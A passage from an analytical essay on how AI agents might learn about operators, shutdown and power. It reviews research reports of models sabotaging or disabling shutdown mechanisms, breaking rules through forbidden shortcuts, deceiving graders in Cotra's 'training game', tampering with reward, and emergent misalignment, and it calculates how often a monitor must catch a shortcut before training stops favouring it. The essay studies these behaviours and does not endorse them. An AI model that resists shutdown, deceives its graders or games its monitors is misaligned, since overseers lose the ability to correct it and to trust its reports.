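To apply this knowledge to itself, the model also has to know that people train, grade and shut down models like it. Cotra calls this situational awareness and describes it as a spectrum. A computer-controlled character in a video game has none. GPT-3 could state that OpenAI had trained it but couldn't use the fact consistently, for example to predict text about its own architecture. Dogs often know they are less likely to get into trouble for stealing food when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren know a lot about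 how their teachers think.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that a highly aware system would know which behaviour its supervisors are looking for and how people might use other copies of it. An early version of GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of a set of questions about its architecture and training, but Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness also requires a system to plan with what it knows.

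### Which conditions text can meet

| Condition | What text can supply | What text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control is present and varies | Countless examples of people stopping and restricting others | Whether anyone does this to the learner |
| The learner can influence it | Good guesses about what changes a supervisor's mind | Whether the learner can do any of those things |
| The effects last | That a dismissal usually lasts longer than a warning | How long the episode is |
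| Reward depends on it | Nothing | Everything |
| The learner can discover this | Ideas worth trying early | Results that confirm or correct them |

Text helps most with discovery. In the earlier example, a learner choosing at random among four actions produced a particular 10-step sequence about once in a million tries. Suppose a pretrained model has a 70 per cent chance of getting each step right. It then completes the sequence in 2.8 per cent of its attempts, and needs about 105 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of completing it at least once, compared with over 3 million for the random learner. Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted a success rate of about 2.8 per cent before they would train a model on a task.

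The fourth condition is different because text can't make reward depend on anything. If the reward for the crates is the same whatever the supervisor does, training also never corrects the model's mistakes about her. A model that has learned from thrillers to expect scheming bosses could keep that expectation through any amount of training in which bosses don't affect the reward.

The first time a pretrained model encounters an off switch, it might also act on what it has read, even if no reward has favoured doing so. The checklist can still show what reinforcement learning would strengthen or correct in such a model, but it can't show that the model will ignore the switch.

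### Shutdown tests on language models

In a well-known test of this by Palisade Research, a model works through maths problems on a computer and is warned partway through that asking for the next problem will trigger a shutdown. Palisade reported that some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar experiment in which the team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 1,000 times under each of several conditions. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem at once, so looking around the file system first counted as a failure even if the model then complied.

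| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn that a shutdown may come and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing it takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in about 500 runs each. (With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.)

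The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. The user had asked for two conflicting things, finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown, and hadn't said which mattered more. When Gemini failed to comply after being warned, its written reasoning always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress.

The experiment shows that Gemini had learned to connect a shutdown with an unfinished task. Its written reasoning made the connection as soon as the warning appeared. Riedl and Harrison's agent, which first met the red button after training, walked back to the blue cell 50 times without treating the button as a cause of its trouble. The test can't show how much of Gemini's knowledge came from text and how much from later training.

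### Confusion, role-play and replies

Commenters on the DeepMind team's post mostly disagreed about what counts as instrumental convergence. One argued that the result was exactly what the theory predicts, because the model had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. On this view, an explicit instruction could outweigh that reasoning without removing it. The instruction also wouldn't stop the model from taking other unwanted actions that helped with its task, and developers can't list all of those in advance.

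One of the investigators replied by distinguishing a model that avoids shutdown because of its particular task from one that training has given a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the experiment gave evidence only of the first, which he found much less worrying because developers could write limits into the instructions and give them priority over the task. The commenter thought the distinction hardly mattered, since a model that concludes anew in every conversation that shutdown is bad for its task would be about as dangerous.

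Telling a model only to follow the user's intent, without mentioning shutdown, could test part of this disagreement. Another commenter predicted that this wouldn't be enough, and the investigator agreed, because the model can't tell what the user intends in such an odd situation. Gemini's reasoning treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance notice, and in 89 per cent of those where the instructions had warned of a shutdown.

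Models have also resisted shutdowns when the prompts didn't stress completing a task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models could protect another AI system from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had got on well with the other system. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts didn't emphasise completing any task, which is a good answer to the complaint about conflicting goals. But a history of friendship is also a strong cue, and human text contains many stories about people rescuing friends.

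Such stories matter if the model is playing a part. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a common view that a model can produce many characters, one of which is the helpful assistant. On this view, a model that resists shutdown may be continuing a story that the prompt began. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, found two studies of self-preservation, one covering 16 major models. It rated the evidence "weakly plausible" because both studies placed models in artificial crises with explicit goals. The review couldn't rule out role-play or simple instruction-following, and neither study looked for less obvious behaviour, such as gathering resources in advance.

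Behaviour during role-play can still cause harm. If a model with access to real controls disables an off switch, the switch no longer works, whichever character the model was playing. But role-play does affect how well a dramatic test predicts behaviour in ordinary work.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to measure that ordinary behaviour in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, such as completing an analysis before the machine running it shuts down. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules, and software checked the computer's state afterwards to see which the model had used. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking it in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight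 models.

The researchers also changed one feature of the tasks at a time. When they blocked the approved procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task, models used the shortcut 15.7 percentage points more often. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that models sometimes break a rule because doing so is useful, even without a dramatic story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that they measured what a model did, not why. Some of the shortcuts they tested, such as moving money from another team's budget, also have little to do with the model's own survival.

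### Changing the text and following the training

We can't tell from these tests which stage of training produced a behaviour, because they examine finished models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and varied only the descriptions of AI in the training text. They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table gives the share of misaligned choices after pretraining. The documents added to the training text matched only one of the two sets of questions.

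| Text about AI | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guesses at random between two options scores 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse. The rise also didn't carry over to the other questions. The fall to 9 and 6 per cent is much more convincing, especially since the extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text.

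Many of the documents about good behaviour describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it. The model that chose misaligned actions least was therefore trained on many examples that show what such actions are for. This is clearer evidence than most of the results from games that an agent can know about power without being inclined to seek it. It also suggests a partial answer to the objection about role-play. If the assistant is a character that the model learned from text, changing the text changes the character, and therefore how the model behaves when it plays that character.

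The difference remained after further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text showing good behaviour chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, and their models were too small to carry out long tasks. Their filter removed text about AI but not text about human politics and business, so even the filtered model was trained on text about bosses and prisons.

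Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied reinforcement learning in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They tested 16 saved stages of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. Another language model judged whether each answer showed that kind of reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
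|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Most of the rise that the paper places early in reinforcement learning came before reinforcement learning began. The five stages tested between that point and step 200 all scored between 34 and 41 per cent, so the peak is a single high score, and the main judge and a second judge agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers behind it. The later fall that the paper describes is better supported. It continued over several stages, the judges agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers, and a larger version of OLMo also scored lower at the end (22.4 per cent) than at the start (35.5 per cent).

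The fall fits the fourth condition. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct maths answers or working code gives it little direct incentive to preserve itself or gain resources. But they measured what the model wrote, so it may still have the knowledge. They also cut every response at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which is short for a model trained to reason at length. If later versions used more of that space to reason first, the judges would have seen less of what the model would go on to do.

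### The training process as an environment

Developers now train agents on tasks much longer than maths problems, often with real software and simulated colleagues. A model in such training encounters several things that resemble an operator.

| Part of training | What it does | When reward could teach the model about it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Set the task and react to the model's work | Their reactions vary and affect the score |
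| Graders | Turn an attempt into a number | Whenever attempts get different scores |
| Monitors | Flag or stop certain attempts | A flag lowers the score, or a stop ends the attempt early |
| Tool limits | Block certain files, websites or purchases | The limit costs reward, and something the model does can change it |
| Resets | Restore the starting state | The model can affect when a reset comes and loses reward by it |

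A setup can include every part in the table and still teach nothing about people. For example, the grader may be a set of tests, the monitor may be a list of forbidden commands, and the user may be a script that repeats the request. A fixed tool limit is like a wall in a gridworld. But if the limit is a budget that a simulated manager will increase when the model gives her a good reason, the model can learn something about people who control resources.

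Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds half the time and a forbidden shortcut raises this to 80 per cent. A success scores 1, and a monitor catches the shortcut with probability $q$ and sets the score to 0. The shortcut then scores $0.8(1-q)$ on average, so training favours it unless the monitor catches it more than 37.5 per cent of the time. If the monitor sets the score to $-1$ instead, this threshold falls to about 17 per cent. If the monitor only writes a report for staff to read later, detection doesn't affect the reward, and the shortcut averages 0.8 however often the monitor catches it.

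The developers are the people most like operators. They watch training, change the rewards, discard versions they don't like and decide when to stop. In Cotra's account, a company that notices bad behaviour changes the training data or the reward, trains again and checks whether the behaviour has gone. She says this is broadly how companies already make their products safer. But the developers act between episodes, as OpenAI's researchers did when they penalised hiders for leaving the play area. An agent whose behaviour in one episode led them to change the rules would not be rewarded or penalised in that episode for causing the change.

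Unlike the hiders, a language model is trained on text about AI companies and their methods, so it could connect a strange task with the people who might be testing it. It would not have learned this from reward, and nothing within an episode would show whether its beliefs about the developers were right.

### Cotra's argument about human feedback

In a 2022 essay, Cotra argues that a training method she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks" would reward a model for understanding people. Developers pretrain a large model, then use reinforcement learning to train it on everything from programming to business advice, with much of the reward based on people's judgments. The essay follows an imaginary model called Alex that becomes capable enough to automate scientific research.

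People make predictable mistakes. When a grader is wrong and the model knows better, the model scores higher by agreeing with the grader than by telling the truth. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model called Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by keeping quiet. Graders may also prefer answers that flatter their politics, or notice quick benefits more readily than slow harms.

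Training on varied tasks with varied graders favours a model that understands people over one that memorises their mistakes, as varied overseers would in the warehouse. Developers also encourage this understanding on purpose, because an assistant that knows what people want is more useful. And a model that helps with AI research has to learn how people train and grade models like itself.

From this, Cotra concludes that training would push Alex to make its behaviour look as good as possible to the people judging it, even where this conflicts with what they really want. She calls this playing the training game. More careful graders would change which answers score best, but she expects them to still make some mistakes. Honesty would score worse unless developers removed every case where deceiving the graders raises the score, and even then it would only tie.

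The size of this reward depends on how often graders are wrong and how well the model can predict their mistakes. Suppose they misjudge 5 answers in 100, and the model always knows the right answer. Honest answers would score 95, and a model that perfectly predicted the graders would score 100. But a model that spotted only half of their mistakes, and wrongly suspected a mistake in 3 other answers, would score 94.5. A crude first attempt at predicting the graders may therefore not increase the reward, which is the hard path Ngo describes. Pretraining makes this path easier because the model starts with a better idea of what people get wrong.

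A learner can also exploit a grader's limits without understanding people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched through a camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. It only had to find a position that got good ratings. A language model can likewise learn the quirks of the scoring programs that are often used in place of people's ratings.

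Cotra isn't persuaded by the objection that training might favour honesty because honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy. She thinks it risky to rely on training being weak in exactly the way that suits us. But she says her story is simplified and she isn't confident in it. The story assumes a company that takes only the most obvious precautions and a model far more capable than those of 2022.

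The part of her argument about modelling graders is quite convincing if people's judgments vary and decide the score. It covers two of the five lessons, oversight and persuasion, but covers shutdown and resources less fully. In the first phase of her story, people can turn Alex off or go back to an earlier version at any time, but Alex is rewarded for good ratings and gains nothing by resisting people's control. Her argument for expecting a takeover depends on what Alex does later, when it has more influence over the outside world.

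### When the agent can reach its own feedback

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, raise a similar worry without assuming that people make mistakes. They analyse an idealised agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. We might send it a large reward to tell it that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent can't tell whether that thing or the sending of the reward satisfied us, and no observation can show that it was the thing in the world.

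Suppose the warehouse supervisor counts the crates and types the number into a ledger, and the robot receives the number in the ledger as its reward. The robot considers two explanations, that reward depends on the crates and that it depends on the ledger entry. The crate count and the entry have always matched, so its experience doesn't favour either explanation. Suppose it starts 90 per cent sure of the first. An ordinary shift earns 10 points under both. If it could write 1,000 in the ledger without delivering anything, it would expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points. If it tried this, it would receive the 1,000 points, and the second explanation would look right.

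The robot gains from this only while nobody corrects the entry. A supervisor who can change the ledger can also take the points away, so a robot that is rewarded for controlling its feedback also has a reason to control her. If corrections reach the robot only after the episode, the reward gives it no reason to take her into account.

The argument applies to an agent that forms explanations of its reward and plans with them. A network trained by trial and error may do neither. It does more of whatever scored well, and if it can never reach the ledger during training, it has no successful attempt at changing it to learn from. Turner's argument that trained policies don't optimise reward is also an objection. A language model falls between the two, since it has read about databases and grading software and could suspect that a score is only a number in a file, even if it has never changed one.

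Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and raise concerns about each. One is myopia, making the agent care only about rewards in the near future. Another is imitation, where the agent copies what people do instead of trying to maximise a score. They also consider inferring people's goals from their behaviour and making agents cautious about risky or unusual actions.

### An interest in the scorer

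According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation organisation METR concluded in August 2026 that agents involved in a security incident that July seemed driven by an interest in how their test's scorer worked. This is evidence that the agents had learned about scoring, but not yet that they had learned about people, because the scorer is software. It doesn't watch agents, get suspicious or decide whether to keep them running, and an agent can study it without any idea of who built it.

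METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written before the incident, fits this reading. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent can learn to deceive people when their judgment or rules keep it from getting a score, and still not seek control over them afterwards.

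The two kinds of lesson would lead to different behaviour if the people changed but the score stayed the same. An agent that had learned only about scoring would ignore a new manager who could shut it down but had no effect on its current task, while one that had learned about operators might behave differently around her. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind their most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Such an investigation would have to distinguish what the agents learned through reward from what they had already read.

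## Whether lessons about power carry over from analogous settings

An agent can also learn about operators from something that only resembles one. In some of XLand's games, a rival can remove the learner from play for five seconds. A supervisor with an off switch can do much the same to a warehouse robot, so a robot that had learned to cope with the rival might need very few interruptions from the supervisor to learn to cope with her too.

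A setting is analogous to the one we care about if it has the same structure but different parts. For example, one setting may have a gadget and a purple sphere where the other has an off switch and crates. In both, another agent can stop what the learner is doing, being stopped reduces the learner's reward, and the learner's behaviour affects how often it happens. Transfer means using in one setting something learned in another, and it can fail even when the structures match perfectly.

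### What transfer needs

Suppose engineers first train the robot's network on a game of tag. A rival can freeze the network's player for 20 steps by pointing a beam at it from up to five squares away, and the network learns to keep its player away from the rival. Very different lessons could produce this same behaviour.

| What the network has learned | Where it would still help |
|---|---|
| Move away from red shapes within five squares | The same game, as long as rivals are red |
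| Stay out of range of anyone with a beam | Other games with beams |
| Some agents can stop me, and what I do affects whether they do | Anywhere with a rival or supervisor who can stop it |

All of these earn the same score in the game, so the reward does not favour the most general one, which is the only one that would also cover a supervisor.

The warehouse also has to contain a cue that triggers the lesson. The supervisor has a tablet instead of a beam and doesn't chase anyone, so a network that recognises dangerous agents by their beams won't recognise her as one. To judge whether a lesson applies in a new setting, an agent has to remember why something worked as well as what worked. Language-model agents differ in how readily they make this kind of connection. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests them on games whose details change between episodes while the underlying rules stay the same.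 In one game with a series of bosses, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences again.

Even a robot that recognises that its supervisor can stop it still needs a response that works. Hiding behind a shelf works against a beam but not against a person who can halt every robot from an office computer. The old response may also leave the robot worse off. In the off-switch example, the robot gained 4 extra points a round by deferring to a reliable operator. A robot that had learned from rivals never to leave a decision to anyone would miss out on those points.

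### Knowledge, skill and disposition

An agent's knowledge of how power works, its skill at gaining power and its disposition to seek it could each transfer without the others. After its game of tag, the robot might predict that the supervisor can stop it (knowledge), avoid her more cleverly than an untrained robot would (skill), or tend to keep away from anyone with power over it (disposition). Testing for only one of these doesn't show whether the others transferred.

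Better knowledge can even make a bad disposition more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a separate, skewed estimate of what is valuable. Improving the world model makes this agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

### Ngo's chief executive

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo argues that a disposition towards power could carry over from a simulated world to a real job. He imagines training many agents together and rewarding them for something unimportant, such as gathering virtual food. Competition for the food might lead them to invent ways of communicating or to form coalitions, although they are not directly rewarded for either. Developers would then fine-tune the agents by training them a little further on real work. Ngo compares this to humans, who evolved memory, abstraction and theory of mind over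 a very long time and now need only a few years of learning to do a modern job well.

Suppose gathering resources helped in nearly every situation during the long first stage, so training reinforced it until it became a goal in itself. Developers then fine-tune the agent to run a company as chief executive without hoarding resources for itself. The agent might lose the old goal, or it might keep it and work out that it will end up with more resources if it pretends to obey until it has more power. The agent would look like a good chief executive to the developers in both cases.

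Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the goal means undoing something that training had repeatedly reinforced. He expects the same of any motive that was useful almost everywhere in the first stage, and gives building coalitions as another example. His argument is about how training produces goals, whereas instrumental convergence starts with an agent that already has them.

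The extra inference is hard because the agent would have to recognise a company's money as the kind of thing it used to gather. It would also have to know that developers exist, dislike hoarding, and would retrain or replace an agent that hoarded openly. It could learn none of this in a world of food gatherers, where nobody can retrain anybody. A language model could have learned about it from its training text. Ngo named GPT-3 as the system closest to his picture at the time, though he wasn't sure it made sense to say GPT-3 had motivations.

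### An agent that hoards keys

A small experiment supports the first step of this argument, that training can turn a means into something like an end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless.

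The agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests. This earned no extra reward and lowered the discounted total by delaying the reward from those chests. The game displays the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new setting remains capable but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. They suggest that the chest-opening agent learned to value keys partly because it came across keys more often than it was rewarded for opening a chest. Their examples also include the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin to the end of the level.

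The agent trained with a resource that was always scarce, and it kept collecting that resource after the scarcity ended, much as Ngo's chief executive would. But keys looked the same in both sets of mazes, so the agent didn't need analogy to recognise them. Its interest in the pictures of keys suggests that it had learned to move towards things that look like keys, which is much narrower than wanting resources in general.

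Another of their mazes shows how hard it is to predict what a network will treat as similar. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. A later maze study found that shape usually counted for more. Since networks differed even on these simple objects, one that has learned about a freezing rival may not treat a supervisor as the same sort of thing, even if a person would.

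### Why training leaves the wrong lesson in place

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when such levels are too rare to help. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent with the wrong goal can do badly there.

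Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 training level in 200 is distinguishing, meaning that the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour there. An agent with the wrong goal that scores 0 on those levels and perfectly on the rest falls at most 0.005 short of the best average score. Training never finds the exact best policy, and if it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce this agent. If 90 per cent of the situations after training are distinguishing, the same agent could fall short by as much as 0.9.

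Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze and always runs to the corner will then keep meeting mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than choosing levels at random but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

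In the game of tag, everyone who can stop the robot is a rival, so no level separates "avoid being stopped by rivals" from "avoid being stopped by anyone". The share of distinguishing levels is zero, and an adversary searching for them would find none. The proof applies when designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there. Here, that would mean adding someone to the game who stops the robot when stopping is the better outcome.

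### What a second stage of training leaves behind

Ngo's argument also depends on early lessons surviving later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with agents that look for coloured shapes in mazes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, for a total of 108 agents including the originals. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

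The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Features of the first object kept their value after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, which becomes simpler still if every feature is equally easy to learn. Let $w$ hold the value of each feature and let $\phi$ mark the features of the current goal with 1s. A stage of training raises the goal's total value to some level $c$ by changing only the features that the goal has:

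$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{c - \phi\cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi.$$

With $c = 4$ and all values starting at zero, the results are:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent trained in two stages still values crosses, because nothing in the second stage reduced their value. It also values diamonds less than an agent trained only on red diamonds does, because red had already supplied half the value the two-stage agent needed. Its last goal, a red diamond, is worth 4, but a red cross is now worth 5, so in the model the agent chooses the cross about 73 per cent of the time.

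The experiments support Ngo on the survival of lessons that later training does not discourage. In the stages that showed this, the old object was absent from the second set of mazes, so pursuing it never put the agent at a disadvantage, but the developers Ngo describes are trying to discourage hoarding. However, Brown and Young gave both stages equal time, while Ngo suggested that fine-tuning for a real job might begin when training was already 99 per cent complete, which would leave much less time to change an early lesson. The maze agents also cannot pretend to have changed.

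### Games of deception and bargaining

Mazes contain nobody to deceive or bargain with. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three games in which some players have secret roles. In Werewolves, for example, two players secretly kill the others at night, and everyone votes by day on whom to execute. The model first imitated winning players, then learned from wins and losses through reinforcement learning (GRPO) while playing against another model, Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how often it won.

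| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The three training games | 57% | 81% |
| Three new games | 40% | 54% |
| Finding hidden players, new opponent | 41% | 57% |
| Staying hidden, training opponent | 52% | 74% |
| Staying hidden, new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The last three rows combine all six games. The model got better at exposing hidden players regardless of who played them, but its deception improved only against Gemma, the opponent it had trained against, probably because it had learned some of Gemma's habits.

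The gain on new games is less reliable than the table suggests. A second run of the same training ended at 38 per cent on the new games, and the main run fell from 54 to 45 per cent on them with further training, while still improving on the old games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that wins and losses alone don't reliably teach this kind of game, because the final result gives little information about which moves were good.

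He and colleagues also tested whether the games changed how the model behaved as an assistant, using conversations in which it had a reason to hide bad news. The untrained model lied outright in 62 per cent of them. That fell to 47 per cent after imitation and 31 per cent after the longest reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies, such as evading a question or leaving something out, rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and the share of truthful answers barely changed.

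The games had rewarded a similar shift. Hidden players learned to make fewer statements that others could prove false and more accusations against innocent players, which are harder to refute. Because of this similarity, a preference for one kind of deception over another may well have transferred to the assistant, though the model had not become more deceptive overall. Imitation accounted for about half of the fall in outright lies, so winning and losing can't explain all of it.

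Bargaining skills transfer between some games but not others. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained copies of the same small model in six settings, including haggling over a price, dividing camping supplies and agreeing on the terms of a job, then tested every copy in all six. After training, buyers opened below their target price 78 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent. Training on one game improved bargaining in games with similar structures, and training on one game with several issues to trade off helped in nearly all the others. Training on games whose structure had no close match in the set did not help in the others.

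This is the best evidence here that shared structure helps a lesson transfer. But in all six settings the other party could only accept, refuse or make another offer, and could not switch the agent off. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models by having them play games against themselves, also improved on an earlier method in three unfamiliar games, though the gain was smallest in the one about deception.

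Honesty can transfer too. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), general honesty training reduced strategic deception in 13 of 14 combinations of model and setting, even though the training hadn't included those settings.

### When bad advice spreads

A disposition can transfer even from training that involves no game. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2025 on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

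Training a model to give one narrow kind of bad answer can change its behaviour elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this also happens during reinforcement learning, when a model is rewarded for such answers. This looks like strong support for the idea that a disposition learned in a simulated world would carry over to the real one.

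Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning on bad code moves the model towards one of the many reckless or malicious characters in its pretraining text, who also have opinions about dictators. The model would then have learned nothing new about power, and its bad behaviour would extend beyond code because it had taken on that character.

Nadaf tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any harmful training, he had the model process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. He took the difference in the model's internal activity as the pattern for the reckless speaker, and much of this pattern was the same across four unrelated topics. When he removed it throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero.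 Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

These are large effects in both directions, but removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was little bad behaviour left to spread. Nadaf used one model, already trained to follow instructions, so he can't tell whether the pattern came from pretraining. His own training runs on code also failed to reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found between insecure code and the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

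Other studies mostly support the character explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies an internal "toxic persona" feature that researchers can adjust to increase or reduce the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful documents written by people didn't reliably cause misalignment to spread, but questions and answers made from the same content did. This may be because the assistant itself gives the bad answer in a question-and-answer pair, whereas somebody else is speaking in a document.

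*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than only swapping one familiar character for another.

The character explanation seems right for much of emergent misalignment, and it fits Tice and colleagues' finding that changing the descriptions of AI in pretraining text greatly changes a model's later choices. It fits the deception games less well, because a model that had taken on a villain's character should have told users more outright lies, but He and colleagues' model told fewer. A model can also learn from reward and take on a familiar character at the same time, and the two would be hard to separate by testing behaviour alone.

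Attempts to reverse the spread show that a model can keep a disposition without showing it when the cue is missing. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can make a misaligned model behave well again. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which such repairs were only partial. They tried diluting the bad data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and instructing the model during training to produce the bad behaviour, so that it would link the behaviour to the instruction. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training. A developer who fine-tuned Ngo's chief executive and tested it only on office work could likewise miss its hoarding.

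### An agent with no language

An agent trained only in games has not learned about characters from text, or learned a word like "stop" that applies to both a rival's beam and a supervisor's switch. It would have to form any general idea of control from the games themselves. If emergent misalignment depends on familiar characters, it provides almost no evidence about such an agent.

Ngo worried that agents being taught to obey might learn to treat a broad class of artificial agents in a certain way but not extend this to humans, because humans are so different. He warned that people are bad at predicting how an artificial agent's goals will generalise, since they tend to assume it will see the same similarities they do. This difference could also keep harmful lessons from carrying over to humans. For example, a robot that had learned to dodge rivals might not see its human supervisor as something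 to dodge.

Some skills learned with software partners transfer to people, even without language. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) explains that agents trained only with copies of themselves become "brittle and stubborn" when a new partner acts differently. Training with varied artificial partners made agents better at working with unfamiliar partners, including people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that varying the tasks can also help, even when the agent trains with only one partner.

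Training that varies both partners and environments at once is hard to learn from. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt at this performed poorly with standard models, and looks for techniques that could handle it.

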